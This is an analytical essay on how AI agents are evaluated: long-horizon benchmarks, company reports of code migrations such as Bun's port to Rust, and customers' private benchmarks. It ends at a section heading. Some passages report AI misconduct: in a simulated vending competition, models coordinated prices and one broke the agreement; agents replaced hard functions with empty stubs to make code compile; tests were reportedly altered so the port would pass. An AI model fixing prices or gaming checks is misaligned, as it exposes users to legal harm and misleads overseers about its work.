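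Results from inside AI companies show a similar gap. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated success on research tasks needing two to four hours of human work rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by the kind of task. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

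Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Forecasts based on METR's chart give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long. Part of this gap comes from whose working time is measured, because a specialist may be up to ten times as fast as METR's contractors. Even a factor of ten would leave a three- to fourfold difference, which messier work could explain. Naam also compares the company data with an extrapolation from a general capability index, and errors in that extrapolation may account for some of the difference. The company figures still show large gains between March and October.

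### MirrorCode

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark built with METR, has tasks that could take a person months. The agent has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. The 25 programs include data tools, interpreters and compression software. The agent can run the original with any input, read its documentation and see some example tests, but it has no internet access.

To solve a task, the new program must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden, so a table of memorised answers would fail. The grader runs the new program on a separate system without the original, so a program that secretly called the original, like the Rust file that calls C in the migration example, would also fail.

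The Decoder reports solve rates of 56% for Claude Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. With 25 programs, the standard error of each score could be as large as 10 points, so the gap between the top two is weak evidence that Opus 4.7 is better.

Opus 4.7 also rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes this would take an engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks. At $150 an hour for a 40-hour week, the work would cost between $12,000 and $102,000. The best AI versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed on a rarely used command for changing dates. Under the benchmark's rule, they did not solve the task, although most users would probably never notice the fault.

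MirrorCode provides unusually good feedback, which is one likely reason for the gap between a result like this and a METR horizon measured in hours. An agent can compare its program with the original as often as it likes and fix each difference it finds, so few mistakes need to remain. A company migrating an old system can do the same if the old version still runs, but an analyst valuing a private company has no correct financial model to compare against.

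Memorisation may also explain some of the successes, because the programs are open source and the models have probably seen the code in training. The researchers screened the programs for signs of memorisation. Agents rebuilt several that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, so memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the successes. Epoch AI does not rule out that it helped, since even partly remembering how a program was organised could save an agent a lot of work without the screen detecting it.

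The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists the 56% score on 27 June, so the score predates the current generation of models, which would probably do better. Epoch AI has since moved to a leaderboard that drops the smallest programs and has agents write each of the other 15 in two languages, usually Go and the less common Ada. A 50% score on that leaderboard could mean better performance than the earlier 56%.

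### Vending-Bench 2

Some long tests have no correct output to reproduce. In Vending-Bench 2, from the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and deal with late deliveries and refunds. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee and goes bankrupt after missing ten payments. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

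The score is the agent's money at the end of the year, which Epoch AI reports as an average over five runs. The average doesn't show how much the runs varied, which would matter to a business owner. An average of $9,000 could come from five runs that each ended with $9,000, or from four that ended with $5,000 and one lucky run that ended with $25,000.

A final balance also doesn't show how the agent made its money. In a competitive version of the test, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they began coordinating prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Real companies can be prosecuted for fixing prices, so a higher balance earned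 that way could be a reason not to use a model.

Rivals change what a machine can earn, so that figure isn't comparable with scores from the solo test. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year in that test. A model's score can be compared with this estimate as well as with other models' scores, but the comparison doesn't show whether a model fell short because it negotiated poorly, set bad prices or lost track of its stock.

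### Budgets and repeats

An agent can fail a long task because it runs out of time or money. Epoch AI says many software benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 per task, even when the work would take a person weeks. Under such a limit, Opus 4.7 would have stopped long before it finished gotree. A run on one of MirrorCode's largest tasks lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. The current leaderboard allows seven days per attempt, so it would cut off such a run and count it as a failure. A slow but capable model could therefore rank lower there than in the original test, which had no time limit.

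A larger budget doesn't always help. METR has proposed an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement for the same money. Agents are better value below that budget and people are better value above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial in which six models could each spend up to $10,000 per run on speeding up the training of a small language model. People had needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, and the six models' horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The estimate of the human cost is very uncertain, and the models started from code that volunteers had already made 33 times faster, so further gains were hard to find.

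High costs are also why researchers rarely repeat long runs. MirrorCode's leaderboard has 30 tasks and allows three attempts at each, so testing one model takes 90 runs. That would cost about $22,600 if each run cost as much as the gotree run, and $234,000 at $2,600 a run. METR makes six attempts per task, or roughly 1,000 runs in total, and technical faults and checks for cheating usually stretch the work to at least one or two weeks.

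Three attempts are too few to show that an agent is dependable on a particular task, because an agent that fails a fifth of the time will often pass all three. For an overall score, however, adding tasks helps more than repeating them. Suppose an agent, much like GPT-5 on METR's tasks, always solves a third of the programs, never solves another third and solves each of the rest half the time. With 15 programs and three attempts at each, its average score has a standard error of about 11.4 points. Doubling the attempts reduces this only to 11.0, while doubling the number of programs reduces it to 8.1. Both options double the number of runs, but someone also has to select the new programs and write their tests.

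## Company reports of migrations in production

A company report usually describes one successful migration by a model working with a particular team and set of tests. It doesn't show how often similar attempts fail, which a benchmark can estimate by counting successes over many tasks. But company reports cover things the migration benchmarks leave out, such as very large codebases and software already in use.

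### Stripe's one-day migration

In its two sentences on the Stripe migration, Anthropic compares a day of work by Fable 5 with over two months of work by a whole team, but doesn't say what kind of change it was. Renaming a function everywhere and replacing the framework used by every page are both codebase-wide migrations, but the second is far harder. The announcement also omits the number of lines changed, the hours engineers spent on preparation and review, and any defects that appeared afterwards. Anthropic doesn't explain the basis for "over two months" or how big the team would have been, though two months of work is six person-months for a team of three and 20 for a team of ten. Stripe does not appear to have published a fuller account.

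Some retellings greatly exaggerate the claim. The headline of Octopus' *Fable 5 Rewrites 50M Lines in a Day. Who Reviews It?* gives the size of the whole codebase as the number of lines rewritten. If the migration changed one line in a thousand, for example, Fable 5 altered 50,000 lines. WDSEGA's *Claude Fable 5* changes "a whole team" to "their whole team" and calls the migration a benchmark, although it was a single job with no scoring rule.

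Stripe also had unusually good tests. In an article on how it runs them, Stripe reports about 100,000 Ruby test files containing 1.2 million test units, which would take four months to run one after another. It runs them in parallel and selects the ones that a change could affect, so a build takes minutes. The tests could therefore quickly show whether any model or tool working on that codebase had broken something.

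### Stripe's earlier conversions

Stripe had made very large changes to its code in a day before, without Fable 5. Stripe's *Formatting an entire 25 million line codebase overnight* describes a Saturday in 2024 when two engineers ran a conventional formatter, rubyfmt, over its Ruby code. A formatter changes the layout of code, such as spacing and quotation marks, but not what the code does. The codebase had 25 million lines in 62,213 files, and the engineers held back only a tiny minority of files that rubyfmt couldn't yet handle. They checked the results with a tool they had built to compare the grammatical structure of files before and after formatting. The article doesn't say how many lines changed. The 25 million in its title is also the size of a codebase.

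In March 2022 Stripe converted more than 3.7 million lines of JavaScript from Flow to TypeScript, two systems for declaring what kind of data each piece of code expects. According to Stripe's *Migrating millions of lines of code to TypeScript*, a script did the conversion and the team merged it as one change on a Sunday. The first trial on this codebase left over 97,000 errors that the script had to suppress. The team improved the script until 37,000 remained, then shipped the code with those still suppressed. Manual testing in the final week showed that the site no longer loaded translations for people using it in languages other than English.

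Each of these changes landed in a day after long preparation. The TypeScript conversion took about a year of work. One programmer started rubyfmt in 2018, and two Stripe engineers worked on it full time from 2022.

Fable 5 might have done its migration similarly, by writing a script that made the same edit everywhere. If it wrote and tested that script within the day, it did work that had previously taken Stripe's engineers months. If the engineers had already prepared the tools and the plan, the model contributed much less. The number of lines and days would be the same in both cases, so those figures alone can't measure the model's contribution.

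Estimates of manual work can be just as hard to interpret. According to Anthropic's *Customer story* about Stripe, a team used Claude models to move 10,000 lines from Scala to Java in four days, compared with an estimated ten engineering weeks. The story doesn't give the size of the team, so the labour saved is unclear. One engineer would have used four working days instead of the estimated 50, saving 92% of the labour, but a team of five would have used 20 and saved only 60%.

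### How Bun moved from Zig to Rust

The port of Bun is much better documented. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, installs packages and runs tests. People download it over 22 million times a month, and Anthropic's Claude Code depends on it. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version in Zig, a language where programmers must release memory themselves. Bun kept having crashes and memory leaks, many of them from mistakes that Rust's compiler would reject or its automatic cleanup would prevent.

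Sumner (2026) begins *Rewriting Bun in Rust* by disclosing that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, that Sumner works there, and that a pre-release version of Fable 5 did much of the port. The report therefore comes from the model's seller, but Bun's code is public, so outsiders can check many of the claims.

Sumner decided to translate the 535,496 lines of Zig file by file and leave any redesign for later. In about three hours of discussion, he and Claude produced a set of rules for expressing Zig patterns in Rust. Agents then examined every field in Bun's data structures to work out how long the program needed to keep that field's memory. Sumner tried the method on three files before the full run on 1,448. According to Anthropic's guide to code migrations (2026), one agent translated the trial files using the rules, and another translated them as an experienced Rust programmer would.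 A third compared the results and wrote new rules.

In the full run, up to 64 agents worked at once. For each file, one agent translated the code, two looked for faults and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw the changed code but not the reasoning behind it, and were instructed to assume it was wrong. In one case, they caught code that compiled but would have freed the same memory twice.

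The process broke down several times. Within two minutes, agents were interfering with one another's work in the shared repository. When told to make the code compile, some agents replaced difficult functions with empty ones. Later, the tests used so much disk space that the machine crashed. Sumner monitored the agents for most of the 11 days and, when a mistake kept recurring, changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

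None of the translated code worked at first. The agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, then started on the tests. Two days after the first run on Bun's automated testing system, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port on 14 May, once all the existing tests passed on all six platforms.

### The cost and the time after the merge

Sumner puts the cost of the port before the merge at about $165,000 at listed prices. Fable 5 costs $10 per million tokens of new input and $50 per million tokens of output. The port used 5.9 billion new input tokens and 690 million output tokens, which comes to $93,500. The remaining $71,500 or so would cover 72 billion tokens that the agents reread from a cache, at about $1 per million. The total excludes Sumner's time and all work after the merge. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic employees don't have to pay for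 their tokens.

Sumner estimates that porting the code by hand would have taken three engineers about a year. Each would have had to translate roughly 700 lines per working day, so the estimate doesn't look inflated. But Sumner also says that Bun would never have ported the code by hand and would have kept fixing memory bugs one at a time. The port was therefore an extra expense in return for better software, and it didn't save Bun the three engineers' salaries.

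Claude Code started using the Rust version on 17 June. Willison found the version number of a then-unreleased Bun in an installed copy of Claude Code, which supports this. The first stable release for everyone else came on 20 August, 98 days after the merge (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026, *Bun 1.4*). Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* lists a series of missed release dates, starting with 7 July. The release also contained many new features, so it's unclear how much of the delay came from the port. The "11 days" figure is the time until the tests passed, and users waited much longer for a stable version.

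### Tests, regressions and unsafe code

Bun's tests are in TypeScript, so the same tests could check both the Zig and Rust versions. On Debian Linux, 60,624 tests made almost 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner reports that the port skipped or deleted none of the tests. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* relays a complaint that some tests had been changed so that the Rust version would pass.

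Both could be true, because changing a test isn't deleting it. Some changes may have been justified. For example, one test expected Bun to report an error when it read a file with 25,000 levels of nesting. The Rust version needed less memory for each level and read the file successfully, so it failed the test. A list of every edited test, with reasons, would help show which changes were justified.

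By 8 July the team knew of 19 regressions, faults that the port had introduced, and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside an "assert" check, but Rust removes "debug_assert" checks, and any code inside them, from release builds. One such check contained a step that Bun needed for updating web pages during development, so the feature worked in the programmers' debug builds but failed for some users. An agent had also left a temporary number in place of a calculated one, which cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that some real projects exceeded.

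The count of 19 predates the stable release, so the final number is probably higher. Bun fixed another 202 issues in version 1.4.1 in September, but its release notes don't separate the port's mistakes from older bugs.

Rust's protection against memory errors is also incomplete. Programmers can mark a block of code as unsafe, which lets it do things the compiler can't check. Sumner says about 4% of Bun's Rust is in unsafe blocks, although the figures given, 27,000 lines out of 780,000, come to 3.5%. Most of these blocks are a single line, often a call to one of the C or C++ libraries Bun still uses.

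Bun's AI-generated *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 unsafe blocks in May and estimated that about 9,300 could become safe code. In July, Sumner still counted around 13,000. The audit also found functions that weren't marked unsafe but could cause memory errors. abhay-byte (2026), in *Bun Rust Rewrite*, summarises a public report of one such function, which could leave the program using memory it had already released. The share of unsafe lines therefore understates how much code needs careful review.

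### Measured gains and outside criticism

Sumner compares the Rust version with the last Zig version on several measures.

| Measure | Zig version | Rust version |
|---|---|---|
| Memory after 2,000 repeated builds | 6,745 MB | 609 MB |
| Program size on Linux | 88 MB | 70 MB |
| Web requests per second, using Bun's own server | 169,600 | 177,700 |
| Median startup time of Claude Code on Linux | 517 ms | 464 ms |

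Not all of these improvements came from changing the language. The initial port removed 6.8 MB of the 18 MB saved on Linux, and Sumner attributes that largely to overuse of one Zig feature in the old code. Later work, such as removing unused data, saved the rest.

Kelley, who created Zig, objects in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that the team could have made the size reductions in Zig, and says Zig already supported the optimisation behind Sumner's speed gains. The memory improvement is more convincing as a benefit of Rust. An earlier attempt to fix that leak in Zig never went ahead, partly because Zig lacks automatic cleanup and the team was less confident in the result. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) concludes that nobody knows whether restructuring the Zig code would have been cheaper. That matters more for judging whether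 Bun needed the port than whether Fable 5 could do it.

Kelley's objection to the tests is more relevant to the model. If the test suite missed so many bugs in the Zig version, it could also miss new ones in the Rust version, and the regressions confirm that it did. The suite was still valuable because failures in 972 test files gave the agents a lot to correct before the merge. Kelley also calls the million lines unreviewed. Sumner describes AI review of every line and a lot of manual reading, but does not claim that a person read every line.

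Kelley also points out that Sumner gives no compilation times. The Zig compiler project, which is about the size of the old Bun, builds from scratch in 16 seconds on Kelley's machine. If the Rust version takes much longer, Bun's programmers lose time on every full build.

The best outside evidence comes from Prisma (2026), which sells database software and runs customers' applications on Bun. Its engineers had encountered two faults in the Zig version. In the first, a program that repeatedly read the same file kept using more memory. In a public test, memory use passed a 900 MiB limit after about 96 reads on the Zig version, but peaked at about 118 MiB over 4,096 reads on the Rust version. In the second, Bun did not detect that its database connections had died while an application was paused, so new queries waited forever. The Rust version recovered in Prisma's tests.

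Prisma launched its service on a preview of the Rust version of Bun. It had reason to choose carefully, because its customers would suffer if Bun failed. Prisma concluded only that the Rust version behaved better under its workload. The tests compare two versions of Bun that may differ in more than language, so they are stronger evidence that the port worked in production than that Rust fixed these particular faults.

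### Reports from other companies

Most of the migrations below involved test code, which is less risky to change because customers don't run it.

| Company | Tool | Work | Time | Estimate by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Several language models | About 3,500 test files | 6 weeks | 1.5 engineer-years |
| Asana | OpenAI's Codex | Over 3,000 test files | 2 weeks | 5 years, about $6 million |
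| Uber | Fixed rules | 75,000 test classes, 1.25 million changed lines | 4 months | None published |

OpenAI advertised Asana's migration as five years of engineering work done in two weeks for about $12,000. In *We need to talk about migrations with AI*, Gergely asked Dan Ubilla, who leads developer productivity at Asana, where the comparison came from. Five years was how long Asana expected the migration to take as a low priority, not how long a full-time team would need. Asana calculated the $6 million cost of doing the work by hand by multiplying a generous estimate of the time per file by the number of files, adding some related work and applying an hourly rate.

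That comes to around $2,000 per file. Airbnb moved tests between the same two libraries and estimated the work at 1.5 engineer-years, according to Covey-Brandt's *Accelerating Large-Scale Test Migration with LLMs*. At Airbnb's rate, 3,000 files would take about 1.3 engineer-years, or roughly $390,000 at the $300,000 a year that Gergely uses for an engineer. The advertised cost of $12,000 was 500 times lower than Asana's estimate but only about 32 times lower than this one. Asana's remaining files may have been harder, because it had already converted many of the easy ones, but the $12,000 leaves out one and a half weeks of engineering time, worth about $9,000. The migration still looks like excellent value, though the saving looks much smaller than advertised.

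Airbnb was a customer of the companies whose models it used. Its system converted 75% of the files in four hours and reached 97% after four more days of repeated attempts. Engineers then spent a week finishing the rest, starting from the models' drafts. Airbnb did this in early 2025, with much weaker models than Fable 5.

Uber, which also doesn't sell a frontier model, relied on a rule-based tool for its JUnit migration, although Gergely lists it among the migrations done with AI. Mishra and Vejju (2026) report in *How Uber Executed A JUnit Migration at Massive Scale* that Uber tried generative AI for converting several files at once and that it was "unsuccessful". AI helped only with debugging. The engineers used OpenRewrite, which scored 7.0% on FreshBrew, and wrote extra rules for Uber's own code. Their script skipped files with patterns it couldn't handle and kept a change only if the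 tests passed.

Mishra and Vejju don't name the AI models or describe how hard the team tried to make them work, so a current model might succeed. But their result shows that even a change of more than a million lines may not need AI if the edits follow regular patterns. It also shows that a tool with a low benchmark score when working alone can still succeed when engineers adapt it to one codebase.

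### Why successful ports coexist with low benchmark scores

On Vals AI's migration benchmark, Fable 5 passed every hidden test in only six of 120 migrations between modern languages. Yet it did much of the Bun port, which was larger than any of those programs. The results differ partly because the benchmark and the port had different standards of success. Bun's port passed all its existing tests but still had at least 19 differences that mattered to someone. SWE Refactor Bench uses agents to find such differences and would probably have rejected the port, but Sumner could merge it and fix the differences later.

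More feedback and a larger budget also made the port easier. Bun's agents could run a huge test suite repeatedly and see what failed, while benchmarks usually hide at least some tests. The 64 agents could have worked up to about 17,000 agent-hours over 11 days, compared with a maximum of 30 hours per migration on SWE Refactor Bench. The port cost more than a thousand times as much as running the leading models on one task in Vals AI's benchmark.

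Sumner also knew the code better than anyone. Gergely argues in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that a port like this needs a motivated engineer who knows the codebase, a very robust test suite and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing how well the port will work. An agent in a benchmark normally works without such an engineer, who could notice it filling the program with empty functions.

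A company can also discard a bad result. Mike Krieger, who co-leads Anthropic Labs, moved an internal tool from Python to 165,000 lines of TypeScript. Anthropic describes this as a weekend's work, but Krieger ran the whole migration three times and threw away the first two versions, and automated testing then ran for four nights in a row. ScarfBench, by contrast, gave each agent one attempt at each task.

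Krieger's case also shows that the tests don't have to exist before the migration. A script ran seven realistic scenarios on both versions and compared the results, and Claude later wrote more tests. These checks probably catch fewer mistakes than Bun's suite would. Anthropic advises running such tests on deliberately broken code to make sure they fail.

Failed migrations mostly stay private. If 200 companies each tried a migration with a 5% chance of success, about ten would succeed, and readers might see ten impressive reports and no failures. Anthropic says its developers migrated ten packages in a month but doesn't say how many they attempted, so readers can't calculate a success rate. An expert team with good tests may have a much better than 5% chance of success, but the published cases aren't enough to establish that.

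### What a case report should disclose

A reader could judge these reports much better if each included:

- **The change:** what the team replaced, how many lines changed, and which edits a model, a conventional script or a person made.
- **The work:** the model and harness, the total cost, every attempt including discarded ones, and the hours people spent from preparation to release.
- **The checks:** which tests existed beforehand, which ones changed and why, and how much of the code people reviewed.
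- **The result:** defects, reversals and performance over a stated period after release, with faults that the migration introduced listed separately.
- **The comparison:** how the company estimated the time by hand, and whether a conventional tool could have done the job.
- **The interests:** any ownership, payment, free usage or early access that connects the company to the model's seller.

Sumner's post covers most of this but doesn't give the hours people spent or list edited tests. Stripe could disclose nearly all of this information about its own migration without publishing any of its code.

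## Private benchmarks built by customers

A company can avoid one weakness of case reports, that they leave out failures, by building a private benchmark. It turns its past work into a fixed set of tasks and runs every new model on all of them. The tasks resemble work the company would give to a model, and developers can't train on them if they stay unpublished.

### Turning past work into tasks

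Snowflake, which sells data software, describes one such benchmark, SnowPR, in *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale*. SnowPR consists of 65 code changes that Snowflake's engineers had already reviewed and merged. The agent receives the code from before the change and a description of what to build. Snowflake then grades the result with hidden tests that its engineers wrote for the real change.

Snowflake first used a model judge to narrow down thousands of merged changes. It kept a task only if the tests passed with the real change and failed without it, then put each remaining task through 11 automatic checks and a review for weaknesses. Another team samples 10% more coding tasks than it needs because agents' attempts expose faults that earlier checks missed, according to AI Engineer (2026).

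Merged changes are a convenient source of tasks, but they leave out work that engineers abandoned. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, instead starts from requests that its own engineers typed. *How we compare model quality in Cursor* (Jain, 2026) describes a tool that traces finished code back to the request that produced it, so each task has a real request and a solution that somebody accepted. This method excludes requests that the agent failed to complete and that led to no finished code, so the tasks may be easier than requests as a whole.

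A bank or law firm also has to remove confidential details before graders or contractors see its tasks, and the replacements have to be consistent. If a question refers to "Company A", the credit agreement must too, or the model can't find the answer. Removing too much can change the task, because analysts use a company's name to work out which industry's norms apply. Running a test sends its questions to the model's provider, so keeping them private also depends on the provider not training on them.

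The company then chooses a grader and keeps the tasks from anyone tuning a model or its instructions. It should run the old and new models in the same harness so that it can tell whether the model caused a difference in results. A company choosing a finished product can instead vary the harness. Snowflake ran Claude Opus 5 on SnowPR in four harnesses, and in one of them the model solved 62 of the 65 tasks at least once in three attempts. By that measure, SnowPR is close to saturation. It still helped Snowflake find where agents struggle in its own code, since they passed 80% of attempts at changes in Java alone but only 55% at changes that spanned Java and C++.

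### Hebbia's method

Hebbia's customers mostly want answers from long financial documents, which can't be graded by running code. Hebbia says its 2025 benchmark has more than 600 questions based on customers' work. Some ask the model to extract information, such as a company's revenue for the quarter or every question a particular analyst asked. Others ask it to summarize management's views or to reason, for example about which questions management struggled to answer.

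Hebbia published the statistical method separately. For summaries and reasoning, a model judge scores each answer from 1 to 5 on six criteria:

- plausibility
- relevance
- specificity and detail
- insight
- logical coherence
- conciseness

The grader scores each criterion in a separate call, so that a good impression on one can't influence the score on another. It is given three good and three bad examples for each criterion.

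The recorded score is usually not a whole number. A language model assigns a probability to each word or number it could write next, and Hebbia uses those probabilities to take a weighted average of the possible scores. If the judge gives a 60% probability to a 4, 30% to a 5 and 10% to a 3, the answer scores 4.2. This keeps some information about the judge's uncertainty that would be lost if Hebbia recorded only the most likely score, 4.

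Each model answers every question three times, and Hebbia repeats this procedure 50 times. It then compares pairs of models with a permutation test, which pools the two models' scores, shuffles the labels showing which model earned which score, and recalculates the difference between the averages. After 10,000 shuffles, Hebbia counts the real difference as significant if fewer than 5% of the shuffled differences are at least as large in either direction.

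In Hebbia's tests, GPT-5 and o3 led on summaries and reasoning. GPT-4.1 did better than GPT-5 on extraction, where GPT-5 tended to be wordy and break formatting instructions. The results for Claude are less clear, because Hebbia ranks Claude 4 Opus among the best at extraction in its introduction but places Claude models in the middle when describing its method.

Hebbia compared its automatic scores with scores given by former hedge fund and private equity investors. It reports strong agreement but gives no figure for it, whereas PRBench published a kappa. Hebbia also acknowledges that a judge may favour answers written in its own style and that small changes to the judge's instructions can change the scores.

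### False positives among many comparisons

Hebbia ran hundreds of tests across models, criteria and questions. A test at the 5% level has a one-in-twenty chance of finding a significant difference between two equally good models, so about ten in 200 such comparisons would appear significant.

Hebbia discusses this problem but decided against the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 200 tests, the threshold would be 0.00025, and many real differences would not meet it. Hebbia instead points to its 10,000 shuffles, which make each p-value more precise but don't reduce the number of false positives expected from running so many tests.

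The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Hebbia was considering for later work, is a compromise. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the kth with 0.05 × k/200. For 20 results to count as significant, the 20th smallest p-value must be at most 0.005. On average, about 5% or fewer of the accepted differences will be false.

This correction matters little for some of Hebbia's findings. GPT-5 beat every model except o3 on summaries, and a pattern that broad is unlikely to come from a few flukes. A single win on one criterion for one question is much weaker evidence.

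### What a 20% gain means

Hebbia tests each new model against the one it would replace. In July, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 achieved a relative gain of about 20% on Hebbia's test of answering questions and finding citations. Joe Renner, a researcher at Hebbia, had never measured a larger gain from a new model.

A relative gain is the increase divided by the old score, so improvements from 50% to 60% and from 75% to 90% are both 20% relative gains. Over 1,000 answers, the first improvement reduces mistakes from 500 to 400, or by 20%, while the second reduces them from 250 to 100, or by 60%. Of the two improved models, only the one that scores 90% might be accurate enough to change how a firm works.

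Anthropic's article doesn't give the baseline score. It can be at most about 83%, because a higher score could not rise by a fifth without passing 100%. Hebbia's 2025 results don't provide the baseline, because the company expands its benchmark with each release and its earlier method used a scale from 1 to 5.

The rate at which citations matched stayed about the same, but Renner thinks Fable 5 understood the evidence better once it had found it, which would help explain the gain. An older model, for example, might have cited the right clause of a credit agreement but misread an exception in it. Hebbia also ran Fable 5 in its own agent system on open-ended analysis, where the model answered every part of a complicated request, but the article gives no score for that test.

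### Eight attempts at ten tasks

Hebbia's procedure produces 150 answers to each question from each model. These answers reliably show how a model does on that question, but they are weak evidence of how it would do on other questions a customer might ask. Hebbia suggests increasing the repeats from 50 to 100 to detect smaller differences, but this would help only on the existing questions.

It is also unclear how many different questions the repeated tests used. Hebbia's formula gives 5.4 million marking calls for 600 questions, six criteria and, say, ten models. Hebbia mentions only hundreds of thousands of calls, so the repeated tests may have covered far fewer than 600 questions.

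Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark of ten tasks from private codebases licensed from companies. In one task, a billing service is about to reopen but is issuing every invoice without tax. The agent has to write code that applies each business's tax arrangement, respects customers' exemptions and sends addresses to an outside tax service. If the tax service rejects an address, the code must report the problem and still issue the invoice.

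Specific Labs tested eight combinations of model and harness, with eight attempts at each task, or 640 attempts in total. Fable 5.1 in Claude Code had the highest single-attempt pass rate at 38.8%, and GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex came second with 33.8%, a difference of four successes out of the 80 attempts each combination made.

Attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome, so 80 attempts contain less information than attempts at 80 different tasks. If a benchmark has n tasks, m attempts at each, and a correlation of ρ between attempts at the same task, the equivalent number of independent attempts is

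nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the correlation is 0.5, Real-SWE's 80 attempts per combination carry as much information as about 18 independent ones (80/4.5). The standard error of Fable 5.1's pass rate would then be about 11.6 points instead of 5.4, and its 95% interval would be roughly 16% to 61%. The lowest score, GPT-5.6 Sol's 16.2%, is at the edge of that interval. A task-by-task comparison would be more precise, but a five-point gap would still be weak evidence of a real difference.

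At this correlation, even unlimited attempts at the ten tasks would give only as much information as 20 independent attempts, while 80 runs spread over 80 unrelated tasks would give as much as 80.

Too few repeats can also make results misleading. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular web framework, ran each task in its own benchmark three times. It reports that Fable completed around 95% of tasks in preliminary runs but "got unlucky" in the official one. Fable may have been unlucky, but a tester who decides afterwards which run was typical can favour almost any model. It is safer to choose the official run in advance, as Ruby on Rails apparently did, or to combine all the runs.

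### Generating rubrics to a firm's own standard

Most of these benchmarks would benefit from more tasks, but experts have to write the expected answers. *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to reduce that work for financial research. Experts write general guidance once, covering permitted evidence, calculations and how to divide the points. AI agents then produce a rubric for each new question.

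The guidance could differ between firms. One might accept a company's own adjusted earnings, while another requires figures from audited accounts. A public benchmark's rubric has to use one standard, so an analyst who correctly followed the other would lose marks.

For each question, an agent separates the general task from the particular companies and dates. Where possible, it matches the task to one of 200 that already have reusable criteria. A second agent researches the expected values, using only sources available by a stated date. A third agent, running on a model from a different developer, reopens every source and repeats the calculations. Ordinary code enforces rubric rules that the agents can't override, such as reserving more than half of the points for the requested results. If a rubric keeps failing these checks, the system stops so that a person can intervene.

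One question about the shopping company QVC asked for two debt ratios. The draft scoring gave 25 points to each ratio and 25 to a figure used to calculate them, so the two ratios were worth only half the total. The review raised each ratio to 30 points and cut the intermediate figure to 15.

Lee and colleagues scored eight models' answers twice, once with their generated rubrics and once with experts' rubrics. On BigFinanceBench, the two sets of rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.616, which means they agreed on the order of about 81% of pairs of answers, ignoring ties. However, the scores differed by 19 points on average. The generated rubrics therefore look more useful for choosing between models than for deciding whether a model is good enough.

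The generated rubrics contained 60.8% of the experts' criteria with the same expected values on BigFinanceBench, 80.8% on Finance Agent and 40.7% on FrontierFinance (Samaya). A mismatch doesn't always mean the generated rubric is worse, since Lee and colleagues confirmed errors in some of the experts' rubrics. Three in-house analysts at LinqAlpha, the company that led the project, compared both versions for 45 questions without knowing which was which, and each preferred the generated ones overall. Their preferences may be closer to LinqAlpha's guidance than those of analysts at another firm would be.

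The most interesting claim is still untested. Lee and colleagues show that the system follows their own guidance, but they did not give it a second institution's rules and check whether the rubrics changed correctly. The system costs more than simpler generators because its agents do research for every question. A firm would probably still want its experts to check a sample of the rubrics before using them to choose a model.

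### CursorBench's vague requests

Many benchmarks specify exactly what an agent should do, which makes grading easier but leaves out part of an engineer's job. According to Anthropic, one CursorBench task consists of a stack trace (the list of function calls a program prints when it crashes) followed by the word "fix". In another, the user blames the wrong part of the program, to test whether the model will question the user's diagnosis.

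Requests this vague can have many good solutions, and a fixed test might reject some of them, so Cursor uses agents as graders. Jain argues that this is fairer than adding artificial requirements to a request. However, the result then depends on the agents' judgement, and Jain doesn't report how often the agents agree with developers.

Fable 5 scored 72.9% on CursorBench at its highest effort setting, a record at the time. Nate Schmidt, who maintains Cursor's model evaluations, said the result made the team suspect cheating. They read the model's traces (records of its reasoning and actions) on the hardest tasks and concluded that it had solved problems earlier models could not. This is a sensible check that many published results lack. Reading traces would catch an agent that tampered with a test or found the answer in a file, but only if the readers know what to look for.

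Cursor keeps changing the tasks, so scores from different versions aren't comparable. On version 4.1, Cursor lists Fable 5.2 at 61.3% on the same setting, below the older model's 72.9%. The earlier score almost certainly came from an easier version, because version 4.0 added longer tasks. Gemini 4 Neon leads with 65.4% and costs $10.67 per task, compared with $48.11 for Fable 5.2. Neon scores 45.5% at its low setting, so a firm also needs to know which setting produced a result. Cursor warns that small differences may not be statistically meaningful.

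### Would a maintainer accept the code?

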